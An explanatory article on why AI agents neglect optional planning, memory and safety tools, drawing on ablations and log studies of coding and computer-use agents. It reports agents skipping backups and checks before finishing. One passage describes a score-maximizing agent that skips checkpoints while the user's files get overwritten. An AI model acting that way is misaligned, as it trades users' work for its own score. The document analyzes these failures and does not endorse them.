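# Why AI agents neglect the planning, memory and safety tools they are given

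## The tools an agent is given, and what counts as neglecting them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading its result. The model produces only text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, supplies its instructions and tools, carries out its actions and sets the rules for when to stop. Some tools are for doing the task itself, such as a file editor or a web search. Others help the agent work carefully, such as a to-do list, a note file, a test command, or a way to save a copy of the work or ask the user a question. This second group is usually optional, and agents often ignore it.

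Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, counted how often coding agents checked an edit before they made the next one or finished. A recognised checking command followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns that edited a file. A low rate does not necessarily show neglect. A programmer who edits six files and then runs the tests once would score 17% on the same count, and few people would object to working that way. Whether the missing checks were a fault depends on what they would have caught and how much effort they would have taken.

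### How a harness offers a tool

de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines the harness by four elements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface of tools; management of the context, which is the text the model has before it when it writes; and control mechanisms that work whether or not the model obeys. An optional tool belongs to the second element even when its purpose is safety. A rule that blocks an edit until the tests pass is a control. A test command that the agent may run is an offer.

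The harness offers tools to the model as text. On each pass through the loop, it sends the model its standing instructions, the user's request, the history of the run so far and a definition of every tool, which consists of a name, a plain-language description and a schema specifying the inputs. If the model's response is formatted as a tool call, with a tool's name and arguments, the harness detects the format, as *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes, and runs the operation. It then adds the result to the history and the loop repeats. If the model writes an ordinary reply without a call, the loop normally ends. The model never runs anything itself, a point Anthropic's *How tool use works* makes about the company's Claude models. Some harnesses show the model even less at first. For example, an agent sees only the name and description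 of a skill, which is a stored procedure, until it chooses to load the rest, so it has to judge from a line or two whether the procedure is worth reading.

When the model does not call a tool, this loop raises no error and logs nothing. By default, the model decides on each turn whether to call a tool or respond directly, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists the alternatives: a developer can require some tool call, require a particular tool, or forbid calls altogether. Both ways of requiring a call fail when the model is set to reason at length before it answers, and one model, Claude Mythos Preview, rejects them outright. The remaining option is to tell the model in writing to use the tool. Anthropic's *Memory tool* explains that, for the note-file tool, the interface automatically adds an instruction to check the stored notes before doing anything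 else and to assume that the context might vanish at any moment.

In small open models, the choice to call a tool can come down to predicting a single token. Qwen3-8B opens each tool call with a special marker, and *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies the decision by checking whether that marker is the most likely first token of the output. In the middle of a long run, the choice is wider than whether to call a tool or reply in plain text, because the alternative to saving a checkpoint is usually the next edit, which is also a tool call and moves the task forward.

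### Bookkeeping tools and safety tools

A bookkeeping tool keeps track of the work. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, print the full text of one, a to-do list called `update_plan`. According to its description, the model should call it first on any task of about three steps or more, and skip it for a single trivial step. Each call replaces the whole list. Every item is pending, in progress or completed, and exactly one may be in progress at a time. The harness shows the model the current list before every turn. The tool touches no files, so it can help only if the model later reads the list and acts on it.

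Because such a tool works only through text, an agent can often do the same thing without it. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) describes a scratchpad that accepts free-form writing, returns a confirmation, and adds nothing the model could not have written in its ordinary reasoning. An agent with command-line access can also keep its own notes in a file or write its own tests. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, class such notes and tests as artifacts the agent initiates, separate from the infrastructure the harness provides. A log with no calls to the to-do tool is therefore weak evidence that the agent had no plan.

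A safety tool prevents or limits damage. Examples include tests, dry runs, checkpoints, undo commands, stop options and questions to the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, has a tool named `AskUserQuestion`, which Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes as a way to gather requirements or clear up an ambiguity through multiple-choice questions. If an agent is told to clear out "the old database" and finds two that fit, it can ask which one the user means. By default, the question stays open until someone answers it.

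Some protections work automatically, so the agent cannot neglect them. Claude Code saves the state of the code before each user prompt, and the user later chooses whether to restore it. But these snapshots cover only changes made with the file-editing tools. They will not restore a file that the agent deletes with a shell command, so a copy made by the agent beforehand would still be useful.

The two kinds of tool also differ in what can be damaged when an agent neglects them. An agent that loses track of its steps mostly spoils its own result, while one that skips a backup may destroy something outside the task.

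### What a count of calls leaves out

The usual measure is uptake, which is the share of runs, or of suitable occasions, in which the agent calls the tool. Counting by runs and counting by occasions can give very different results. An agent that writes a to-do list at the start of every run and never looks at it again has an uptake of 100% by runs, but close to zero by the occasions on which the list needed an update.

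An agent can also call a tool at the wrong time. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must refund a duplicate charge. Before it issues the refund, it has to establish that this particular charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. If it issues the refund first and looks up the charge afterwards, the customer may still receive the correct amount, and the log will still contain both calls. Looking up a different charge for the same amount is also not enough. Similarly, a test that passed before the last edit does not show that the code still works after it.

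Effective use of a tool changes what the agent does next or improves the result. The failure taxonomy in *APEX-Accounting (2026)* distinguishes between an agent that never identifies a tool for the action, one that identifies the right tool but does not call it, and one that calls the right tool but misreads the output. The third agent has called the tool, perhaps on time, but has not used it effectively.

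This definition needs care when applied to checks, because an agent is right to continue as planned when a test passes. The agent is using the test if a failure would have changed what it did next. If it would have declared the task finished whatever the result, running the test satisfied an instruction but had no effect on later actions. A single log is rarely enough to tell which happened. Lin and colleagues point out that the record of a run shows what information was available and what the agent did, but doesn't establish what the model relied on internally. To find out, an experimenter has to change the tool's output or remove the tool, and see whether the rest of the run changes.

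### When a call is worth its cost

Take one occasion on which the agent could call a tool. Let *p* be the chance of a mishap, *q* the chance that the tool then rescues the run, *L* the loss if nothing rescues it, and *c* the cost of the call. Using the tool is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

with *L* and *c* in the same unit, whether that is steps, minutes or money. Neglect means leaving the tool unused where this holds.

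Suppose a checkpoint takes 1 step, losing a run wastes 60 steps, and going back to the checkpoint works 80% of the time. If the risk of losing the run is *p*, the checkpoint saves *p* × 0.8 × 60 steps on average, so it is worth making when *p* exceeds 1/48, or about 2%. It saves an average of 2.4 steps at a risk of 5%, but only about half a step at 1%, where the agent does better to carry on without it.

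The same numbers show why low uptake can be correct. Suppose a run has 30 actions, two with a 10% risk of such a mishap and 28 with a 0.1% risk, and each mishap loses 60 steps. Saving a checkpoint before every action takes 30 steps and recovers about 11 in expectation. Saving only before the two risky actions takes 2 steps and recovers 9.6, so the better policy has an uptake of under 7%. The threshold is much lower for irreversible actions. If a mishap would lose 10,000 steps, a checkpoint is worthwhile at a risk of one in 8,000.

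Both *q* and *c* are easy to get wrong. *q* should count only the rescues that the agent could not have managed without the tool. Fan and colleagues give their agents a tool that retrieves old outputs which the harness has cut from the context. According to the tool's description, the agent can often just read the file again or repeat the command, so the tool adds very little for outputs that are easy to reproduce. As for *c*, a call takes at least one extra round trip between model and harness, and its text then takes up room in the context. A question to the user may take a few seconds of their attention, or delay the work by a whole night if the agent is working unattended.

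Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a more general version of the test in *To Call or Not to Call*. They ask whether the model needs help with the task, whether the tool would improve its score, and whether the improvement is large enough to justify the call. The gain from a tool is the score with it minus the score without it. The gain can be negative, because a needless call may bring in misleading material, and it can't exceed the points the model would have lost without the tool. The inequality above covers the narrower case where the tool prevents a mishap and does no harm.

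Wu and colleagues' best possible policy compares both outcomes after the fact, and they treat it as an upper bound that no working agent could reach. Neglect should be judged without that hindsight, by the risk at the time of the decision. An agent that skips a checkpoint when the risk of losing the run is 0.1%, and then loses it, was unlucky, but an agent that skips one at a risk of 10% has neglected it even if nothing is lost.

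Whether a checkpoint is worth using depends on whose loss we count. Suppose the mishap is that the agent overwrites some of the user's files when the task did not require it. The task still finishes, and the agent's score counts only finished tasks. In the score *L* is zero, so the checkpoint is a wasted step however likely the mishap. The user has lost the equivalent of 60 steps of work, so the user's threshold is still about 2%. If the score included a tenth of that loss, its threshold would be 1 divided by 4.8, or about 21%, and an agent that maximized the score would skip the checkpoint at every risk between 2% and 21%, where the user would want it. We should therefore judge neglect by the losses and costs of everyone the run affects. By that standard, an agent can neglect a safety tool while doing exactly what its score rewards. Conversely, if the score does not penalize steps that the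 user pays for, the agent has no reason to stop calling tools that achieve nothing.

### Why a useful tool can look useless

Researchers often measure the worth of a tool by ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component and keeps the rest the same. For an optional tool the result mixes two quantities. If the tool does nothing while it sits unused, then

average effect of offering the tool = uptake × effect in the runs that use it

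If a tool raises an agent's success rate by 20 percentage points when called, but the agent calls it in only 10% of runs, the tool will appear to add 2 points. An experiment of ordinary size may well miss that effect, because with 500 independent runs with the tool, 500 without it, and a success rate near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. A null result could therefore mean that the tool does nothing, or that it works very well but agents rarely call it.

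Dividing 2 by 10% does not show that forcing every run to use the tool would gain 20 points, because the agent may have called it only in the runs where it was going to help. Comparing runs that contain a call with runs that don't can also mislead, since agents may use a to-do list mainly on hard tasks, which fail more often with or without one.

It is also doubtful that an unused tool has no effect. Its definition takes up context on every pass, as do any reminders, which are messages the harness inserts during a run to prompt the agent to use a tool or check its work. Anthropic gives this as one of two reasons why Claude Code, by default, no longer offers its to-do tools to newer models in ordinary sessions. The other is that these models keep track of multi-step work without a written checklist. If having the tool available in the example lowered every run's score by 1 point, half of the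 tool's apparent benefit would be gone.

### Three explanations for non-use

The first explanation is that training has given the model a bad habit of moving straight to the next edit, even when a check would be quick and a mistake would be serious. Anthropic reports that Claude calls tools more reliably when it has trained on their exact definitions, so experience with a tool matters. The second is that the model sensibly skips a tool when the benefit wouldn't justify the extra work. In that case, use should rise with the risk, and forcing the model to use the tool on easy tasks should do little but add steps. The third is that the harness presents the tool badly, either by describing it vaguely or by introducing it in the context far from where the model needs it. If so, better wording or a well-timed reminder should be enough to fix the problem.

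These explanations overlap. If a reminder gets an agent to use a tool, it may have made up for a poor presentation of the tool, or it may have overridden a habit that returns once the reminder is gone. The habit may itself have begun as a way to save steps, if the model trained on short tasks where checkpoints were rarely worth a step, or with a score that didn't count the user's losses.

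## What recorded runs show about optional tools

In recorded runs, coding agents use file-editing tools from start to finish but call planning and note-taking tools only a few times. *The Devil Is in the Interface* provides the most direct evidence on why. It compares 11,700 runs, some with a scratchpad or hypothesis tracker and some without, to measure how often agents called the tool and whether having it made any difference.

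The agents worked on 65 bug reports from SWE-bench Live, a collection of real issues in open-source software. Three models (Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) tried to fix each bug ten times with each of six sets of tools, and a fix counted as working if it passed hidden tests. The simplest set was a shell, the command line through which an agent can search, edit and run files. Four other sets each added one kind of tool to the shell: a search tool that accepts plain English, the scratchpad, the tracker, or commands for searching, viewing and editing files. With the sixth set, the agent wrote Python code instead of using a shell. An agent could do much the same things with any of the six, so differences in its behavior should come from the form of the tools.

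### The scratchpad and the hypothesis tracker

The tracker lets an agent record a guess about the cause of the bug, with a confidence such as 0.6, and later mark it as validated or invalidated. Each call returns the full list of guesses. The researchers wanted to know whether such a list would be enough to make agents consider several explanations.

The agent rarely used the hypothesis tracker. In most runs it called the tracker fewer than five times, and in most it either never called it or recorded only one hypothesis. The calls clustered near the beginning and end of the runs. Typically, the agent recorded its first guess and updated the guess's status at the end, when the update could no longer do much to help the fix.

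Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.5 called the scratchpad fewer than ten times in most runs, although their runs with only a shell averaged more than 55 steps. The researchers compared the scratchpad entries with the same model's reasoning in its shell-only runs. Many entries scored above 0.6 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. Some overlap is inevitable because both texts discuss the same bug in the same files. Still, the agents seem to have used the scratchpad mostly to write down what they would have written anyway.

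The share of bugs fixed was similar with all six sets of tools. The researchers also measured consistency with pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same bug all succeed. If an agent makes *n* attempts and *c* of them succeed, then

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. An agent that fixes a bug in nine attempts out of ten has a pass rate of 90%, but a pass^5 of only 50% and a pass^9 of 10%, because nine of the ten possible groups of nine include the failure. The researchers average this over all the bugs. The results for five attempts were:

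| Model | Shell only | With scratchpad | With tracker | With file tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.106 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.290 | 0.268 | 0.282 | 0.304 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.296 | 0.279 | 0.315 | 0.313 |

The scratchpad lowered pass^k for every model, including at seven and nine attempts. The tracker raised Sonnet 4.5's score by about 0.02 at all three attempt counts, slightly lowered Kimi K2.5's, and had mixed effects on Qwen3Coder-30B's. These changes are small. Each bug contributes 1/65, or about 0.015, to the average, so a drop of 0.017 is roughly what we would see if one bug went from always fixed to never fixed. The researchers later tested other tool sets on 72 further tasks but did not retest the scratchpad or the tracker, so the evidence is too weak to conclude that a scratchpad makes agents less reliable.

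The two null results also mean different things. Agents did write in the scratchpad, but their notes were largely redundant, so it is unsurprising that the scratchpad didn't help. They hardly ever used the tracker to compare rival hypotheses, so the experiment measured the effect of offering a tracker. It provides very little evidence about what would happen if an agent kept three explanations open and tested each.

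The paper limits its finding to light text tools like these two, which don't retrieve anything, manage the agent's memory, supply new information about the task or force the agent to reason differently. The finding would not cover a note file that survives after the context is gone.

### Why agents used the file tools constantly

All three models called the file tools often throughout the run, even though these tools also gave the agent no new abilities, since the shell can already search, view and edit files. So redundancy can't be the whole reason that agents neglected the scratchpad. A more likely reason is that writing in a scratchpad is an extra step, whereas an agent has to edit files to fix a bug and the editing tool makes that easier.

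The file tools also prevented mistakes. With only a shell, Qwen3Coder-30B made an average of 1.64 edits per run that left the program broken, and 0.96 malformed commands. With the file tools, these fell to 0.19 and 0.01. The researchers think this drop in errors is why its consistency improved so much. The two stronger models made few such mistakes to begin with and gained less. The tools also added more overhead for them, because they had been combining several operations in one shell command and now did them one at a time. Sonnet 4.5 processed 20% more input tokens with the file tools.

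A tool can matter even if agents seldom call it. Agents used the plain-English search tool far less than the file tools, and mostly near the start, when they were finding their way around the code. With it, Sonnet 4.5 read 64% of the files that successful runs commonly read, up from 58%. It also read more irrelevant files and did not fix noticeably more bugs. Still, a few early searches changed which files the agent read, an effect that dozens of scratchpad entries might not have.

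The design of the tools also affected how often the agent checked its work. When Sonnet 4.5 had only a shell, it often rewrote a whole file several times in a row before running it. It did this much less when it worked in Python, probably because it could edit and run the file in the same action. When an agent rarely checks its work, the reason may be that checking takes a separate step.

### Notes that outlast the conversation

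Notes are more valuable when the agent would otherwise forget what it learned. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on series of 16 to 32 related tasks in simulated applications, such as a cinema booking system. Each task began with a fresh conversation. The agents had instructions to save what they learned about the application, and could also look up records of earlier tasks. In a second series, after each task, the harness erased everything the agent had saved.

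GPT-6 Astra averaged 77.5 points out of 100 with the saved material and 25.9 without it, yet the agent made few calls to save anything. In the tasks before the application changed, GPT-6 Astra tried to write to its memory or skills about 0.9 times per task, GPT-5.5 about 1.1 times and GPT-6.1 Sol about 1.3 times, compared with 13 or 14 calls to the application itself. These counts are almost as low as the scratchpad's, but they may not indicate neglect, because one good note per task may be all that the next task needs.

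Models differed much more in how often they looked up old records. GPT-5.4 looked them up 0.14 times per task, and GPT-5.5 6.41 times. GPT-5.4 scored only 15.0, but this is hard to attribute to its rare look-ups, because it scored close to zero without saved experience. More look-ups did not always go with higher scores, since GPT-5.5 scored 66.2, behind both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which looked up records less often.

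Neglect is easier to see when notes go out of date. At certain points the benchmark changed something without announcing it, such as a resource's location or a rule for using it. The agents apparently worked around the change, since they averaged 12.7 rounds of tool calls on the first affected task, up from 10.7 before. But GPT-5.5 made slightly fewer attempts to update its notes than before. After that first task, even the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had recorded only 38% of the required updates.

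Huang and colleagues also looked at 487 cases in which the agent had correctly saved the old information, so ignorance of the application did not cause the delay in updating its notes. The notes contained 21% of the replacement information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. Some of this delay was unavoidable, because a task doesn't always reveal everything that has changed, but the rest was a failure that counting by runs would not detect.

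### Skills in real sessions and on test websites

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 real-world sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. Its agents invoked a skill in 28% of those sessions and handed part of the work to a second agent in 48%.

Across all the coding agents in the dataset, though, skills accounted for only 0.4% of about 2 million tool calls. Both figures can be right, because an agent needs to load a skill only once to follow it for the rest of the session. If nearly all the skill calls came from Claude Code, its sessions that used skills averaged about two skill calls each. Neither figure measures how often a suitable skill was available. If a developer has installed no relevant skills, uptake will be zero, however readily the agent would use them.

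*SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports much heavier use of skills on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The agent, which ran on the older model GPT-4.1, invoked a skill in 56% of its steps on the shopping site, 53% on the map site, 47% on a site for shop administrators, 38% on a copy of Reddit and 31% on GitLab, a site for managing code. These are averages over all tasks, including the earliest ones, when the agent had not yet learned any skills, so the rate when a skill was available must have been higher.

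Several features of SkillAny encourage agents to use its skills. Each skill is a short program that carries out two to five actions, such as filling in a form and submitting it, so calling one saves steps. In Claude Code, by contrast, loading a skill gives the agent a procedure to read and then carry out itself. SkillAny also selects up to five skills at every step to suit the current page, and prompts the agent to prefer a skill that fits. The timing of the selection seems to matter. On the shopping site, agents with the same short skills completed 34.6% of tasks when the system selected skills at every step, and 27.4% when it selected them once at the start.

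The lower rate on GitLab may be sensible. Li and colleagues suggest that short, general procedures are less useful there because many tasks depend on the state of a particular code repository. High use also has a drawback. The agent needed fewer steps per task with skills (4.8, compared with 6.0 without them), but choosing and processing the skills raised the number of model calls from 5.3 to 9.4.

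### To-do lists, plans and commits

The SWE-chat data include the other bookkeeping tools, but some are hard to count because of how the calls are grouped. `TodoWrite`, Claude Code's original to-do tool, made up 0.4% of all calls. Claude Code's newer to-do commands are grouped with calls that start or message other agents, and that whole category made up 5.7%. To-do lists could therefore account for anywhere from 0.4% to about 6% of calls. In sessions with newer models, a count of zero for `TodoWrite` may only mean that Anthropic had stopped offering it by default.

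Agents almost never chose to enter plan mode, in which Claude Code prepares a plan before it edits anything. The logs contain 608 calls to enter the mode and 2,966 to leave it, which suggests that users usually switched it on themselves. Calls to leave plan mode made up only 0.1% of all calls, but they came last in 14.7% of the turns that a user interrupted. In those turns, the user stepped in after the agent finished its plan and before it could change any code. This is one of the few places where the logs contain direct evidence of effective use, although the user, not the agent, acted on the plan.

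Commits, which save a version of the code that a developer can return to, can also serve as checkpoints. They look much more popular. Commands for Git, the version-control system that makes commits, and for the hosting site GitHub made up 10.5% of calls, though that figure includes commands that only inspect the code or its history. When agents did commit, it was often in the last call of a turn, to deliver finished work. A commit at that point protects the work from later mistakes, but it doesn't help if the agent destroys something halfway through the turn.

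The way Baumann and colleagues collected the data may also inflate the number of commits. Their logging tool attaches each session to a commit, so if a user abandons everything the agent produced, the session may never enter the dataset. The missing sessions probably include many of the worst failures, where we would most want to know whether the agent had kept a plan or made a backup.

Questions to the user made up 0.4% of calls, about as rare as skills. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in around 3% of turns, while users corrected or rejected its work, or reported a failure, after roughly 46% of their prompts. Many corrections concern things that no question would have brought up, such as a bug that neither side had noticed, so the gap between these figures is not good evidence that the agent should have asked more.

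### Whether the missing call was needed

We can't call this neglect without knowing how many of these sessions would have benefited from the tool, and many were probably too short. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The average request took 10.8 tool calls, but half of all requests took two or fewer. Making a to-do list for a two-call job wastes a step. A list is much easier to justify for the longest tenth of requests, which took 30 calls or more, but an overall average combines these with the short ones.

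Zhu and colleagues also found that the three most common tools accounted for over 80% of calls in Claude Code and 95% in Codex, out of 54 and 31 different tools respectively. This is weaker evidence that agents ignore most of their tools than it appears, because the shell is one of the three in both products. When an agent uses the shell to run tests, make backups or write notes, those actions count as shell calls. The public data omits the text of the commands for privacy, so outside researchers cannot separate these uses from other shell calls.

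Even a complete log doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had used a tool it skipped. Suppose an agent works for 30 calls without a to-do list and forgets one of the user's requests. The log can't show whether a list would have helped, because the agent might have left that request off the list or not looked at the list again before finishing.

Test designers can at least establish whether a tool was needed by building tasks whose requirements they know. *ToolFailBench* (2026) separately labels skipping a tool, ignoring its result, inventing an output and using a tool unnecessarily. The best of 19 models avoided these faults 86% of the time. However, each task is a single exchange, so the results don't show whether an agent will remember to use a tool 40 steps into a run.

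In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied longer runs. They gave agents 327 retail tasks and a library of 1,665 tools, and each task required at least five different tools. Agents could see a tool only after searching for it. The researchers had generated the tasks from a map of each tool's inputs and outputs, so they knew every sequence of calls that would lead to the answer. They could therefore classify each valid call by whether it produced new information that at least one of those sequences needed.

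In failed runs, agents made many calls that did not move the task forward. Before 78.0% of these calls, the agent had already found a tool that would have done so. The figure was 71.1% in a harder version that replaced some of the necessary tools with broken or misleading ones. These are percentages of calls, so we can't conclude that agents could have solved the task in 78% of failed runs. The tools were for doing the task, not for planning or safety, but the result shows that agents can overlook a tool they need even after finding it.

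Agents seem to neglect useful tools partly because they favor whatever they found last. About 74% of the unproductive calls used tools from recent searches, while in 45% of the cases where a useful tool was available, it had come up more than two searches earlier. Showing the tool again doesn't always help. In 42.5% of cases, a useful tool reappeared in recent results after the agent had gone off course, and agents still often failed to choose it. They may not have recognized it as useful, which would be a failure of planning more than of memory.

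These agents may also have simply given up too early. To test this, Liu and colleagues told agents in the harder version to keep exploring whenever they were about to finish with a wrong answer. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points, even when an agent could receive this message up to five times. The message didn't identify the tool the agent had overlooked, so we still don't know how many of the failed runs would have succeeded with a better choice of tool.

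## What happens when memory or planning is removed

An ablation measures different things depending on whether the harness or the agent operates the removed component. If the harness shows the model its stored notes on every turn, the difference in scores measures how much the notes help the agent. If the agent has to choose to write notes and rarely does, removing them changes the score less, so a null result doesn't show that the notes are useless.

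Removing memory or planning has had very different effects across experiments. In one experiment, hiding the memory lowered the agent's score by at least 14 points. In others, agents did as well or better without a memory.

### An optional memory that did not help

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The shortest would take a person five minutes or less, and the longest more than two hours. Each model tried every task three times with an ordinary loop and three times with a harness that added a tool called `add_to_memory`. The agent chose whether to write a note, but once it had, the harness automatically showed it that note on every later turn.

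The score was the share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance, from 0 to 1. On tasks that would take a person at least half an hour, no model scored higher with the memory tool than without it. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 without the tool to 0.71 with it, Mistral Small 3.2's from 0.71 to 0.58, Qwen3 30B's from 0.36 to 0.28, and Mistral Nemo's from 0.26 to 0.20.

The researchers count six models as hurt and four as unaffected, but some models with the same reported loss fall in different groups. GLM-4.5 Air, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 each lost 0.03, yet only the first two count as hurt. With about 600 runs per model in each condition, a loss that small could be due to chance. The four larger losses are harder to explain by chance, as is the fact that none of the ten models gained.

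Neither Khanal and colleagues nor the other ablation studies discussed here report how often agents used an optional memory or planning tool, so we can't use the dilution formula to calculate the effect per use. We can still use it to estimate how often Kimi K2.5 wrote notes. A single run can lose at most 1 point, so if the tool has no effect when unused, the model's average loss of 0.14 means that it wrote notes in at least 14% of its runs. We can't set a minimum for MiniMax M2.5, whose score stayed at 0.88. It may have written useless notes in every run or never written any.

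The paper attributes this to the tool's overhead. Writing a note takes a step, and the harness resends the note on every turn. The runs also had a budget of 120,000 input tokens. If that budget counts everything the model reads on each call, notes totaling 500 tokens would use a sixth of it over 40 calls. In an earlier analysis of the shorter tasks, two Llama models had gained slightly from the tool, which is consistent with overhead that grows as notes accumulate. However, the researchers did not measure the overhead directly, for example by counting the runs that hit a limit.

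The notes may also have added little, because the conversation so far stayed in the model's context and a note would mostly repeat what the model could already read.

Results from a small ablation can be unstable. With the memory tool, Mistral Nemo gained 0.05 on the longer tasks in a 19-task pilot but lost 0.06 in the full study. Qwen3 32B lost 0.09 in the pilot but only 0.01 in the full study.

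### Five components in every combination

Removing one component at a time can mislead if its effect depends on what else is in the harness. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, therefore tested all 32 combinations of five components:

- an interface for calling tools
- a memory that carries observations from one step to the next
- an instruction to break the task into sub-goals
- a format for step-by-step reasoning
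- a prompt to evaluate the work after each step

The harness switched each component on or off, so the agent could not ignore one the way it can ignore a scratchpad.

The main test used Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. The score, F1, measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. Over ten repetitions of 100 questions, the agent averaged 0.233 with only the tool interface and 0.177 with all five components. The simpler agent scored higher in eight of the ten repetitions.

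Adding either memory or planning to tools lowered the score only slightly. Tools alone scored 0.233, tools with memory 0.227 and tools with planning 0.222, and both drops could be due to chance. The losses were clearer when components were combined. Adding planning and the reasoning format together lowered the score by 0.052, to 0.181, although adding planning alone lowered it by only 0.011 and the format alone by 0.018.

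Liu calls this cross-component interference, but the components may not actually interfere with one another. A statistical model in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount explained 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations, and it predicted new combinations better than a model with an extra term for each pair. By this account, the full agent does worse mostly because several components each lower its performance slightly. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because much of the variation comes from the large gap between agents with and without tools.

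Planning lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.029, averaged over all the combinations it could join. Memory lowered it by 0.016, which could be chance. Planning did more harm on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the full agent got 24% right and the agent without the planning instruction got 42%. Memory made almost no difference there. Removing it as well left the best combination (tools, the reasoning format and self-evaluation), which scored 43%. The GSM8K figures come from 100 questions, but an 18-point gap is still large.

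These results can't be assumed to hold for long runs with current models. The agent had at most four steps per question and 256 tokens for each, so a memory had very little to preserve and a written plan left less room for the answer. Llama 3.1 8B is also small and dates from 2024. With the 70B version, the full agent matched tools alone (0.372 against 0.369), although a combination of fewer components reached 0.441. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, every combination tested scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the extra components made almost no difference.

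### Memory that the harness maintains

Removing the memory did harm in three studies where the harness kept it for the agent. The largest loss was in *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which studied an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments. The researchers could switch off three parts of the harness: cards with task knowledge, checks that blocked certain bad actions, and a memory of observations and progress. When they hid the memory from the model, the agent looked again at things it had already established, and the number of tasks with at least three such repeats rose from 14 to 48 out of 241.

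The full system scored 85.2, and removing any one of the three parts lowered the score by 14.3 to 20.2 points. Repetition probably doesn't explain the whole loss from hiding the memory. Even if that loss fell entirely on the 48 tasks with repeated observations, their scores would have dropped by about 72 points on average, which is a lot for looking at something again. Some of the tasks that ended in a fatal mistake only when the memory was hidden also contained no repeated observations. The agent may also have lacked facts it needed for later decisions.

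Removing all three parts lowered the score by 47.5 points, close to the 49.3-point total from removing each one separately, so each part seems to have contributed separately. This is unsurprising, because a second agent had read failed runs on training tasks, changed the harness to fix the failures, and kept the changes that passed its tests. Components selected this way should suit that model in that environment. Nobody had fitted the memory in *Beyond pass@1* or the planning instruction in Liu's experiment to the task in this way.

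*Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (Du, Wang et al., 2026) tested a memory that lasts from one task to the next. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 and handled simulated customer-service requests in retail, air travel and telecoms. After each task, the harness used the benchmark's result to record what had triggered a failure and how to recover from it. It also built a graph of the steps to follow in each situation. Before a new task, it added the three most relevant entries from the failure records and the three most relevant from the graph to the agent's context.

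The agent completed an average of 83.09% of tasks with the full system, 77.34% without the memory and 79.50% without the graph. The average fell furthest, to 73.38%, when both were kept but filled by a generic procedure, without the rules the researchers had written for each domain. Reflexion, an older method in which the agent reflects on a failure and tries again, reached 73.02% with the same model and three-attempt limit. The generically filled memory and graph therefore added almost nothing to the benefit of retrying.

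This harness also learned from the benchmark's own evaluation results, an advantage most working agents lack. Du and colleagues note that they have not shown how well the harness would work if similar failures recurred less often.

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of memory. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and operated a desktop computer through screenshots. The harness kept the last three screenshots in view and repeated a briefing about the task before every model call. It also gave the agent a count of its remaining actions and warned it about unsaved work and repeated failures.

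On 93 tasks that involved several applications, this agent scored 83.19 out of 93. Without the briefing and the other signals, it scored 6.11 lower (6.6 percentage points) when it kept only the latest screenshot, and 5.11 lower (5.5 percentage points) when it kept every screenshot.

With one screenshot, an agent copying a value from a spreadsheet into a document can no longer see the spreadsheet once it switches to the document. Looking again takes actions, and seven runs reached the limit of 100 actions, compared with two for the full agent. The loss with every screenshot can't be due to missing images, so either the outdated images got in the way or the agent needed the signals. The experiments did not include three screenshots without the signals, so the results cannot separate these causes. Each score comes from a single run per task, so a difference of one or two tasks could be chance.

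### When the agent has to ask for the information

None of these studies compared giving an agent memory automatically with giving it the same memory only on request. Yu and colleagues come closest, but they supplied skills and screenshots instead of notes.

In the full system, a preliminary agent inspects the computer, selects the skills that seem relevant and puts their full text into the main agent's instructions. Without this stage, the main agent could still open any skill itself, but it completed 47 of 50 tasks, while the full system completed all 50. In two of the three failures, the agent broke a convention that the skills state. In one of these, the task referred to "the current directory", meaning the directory of the open terminal, but the agent worked in the home directory. Either it never opened the skill or it didn't apply the rule. These two failures are what we would expect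 if an agent neglected an optional skill, although three tasks out of 50 is a small difference and the change also removed the inspection of the computer.

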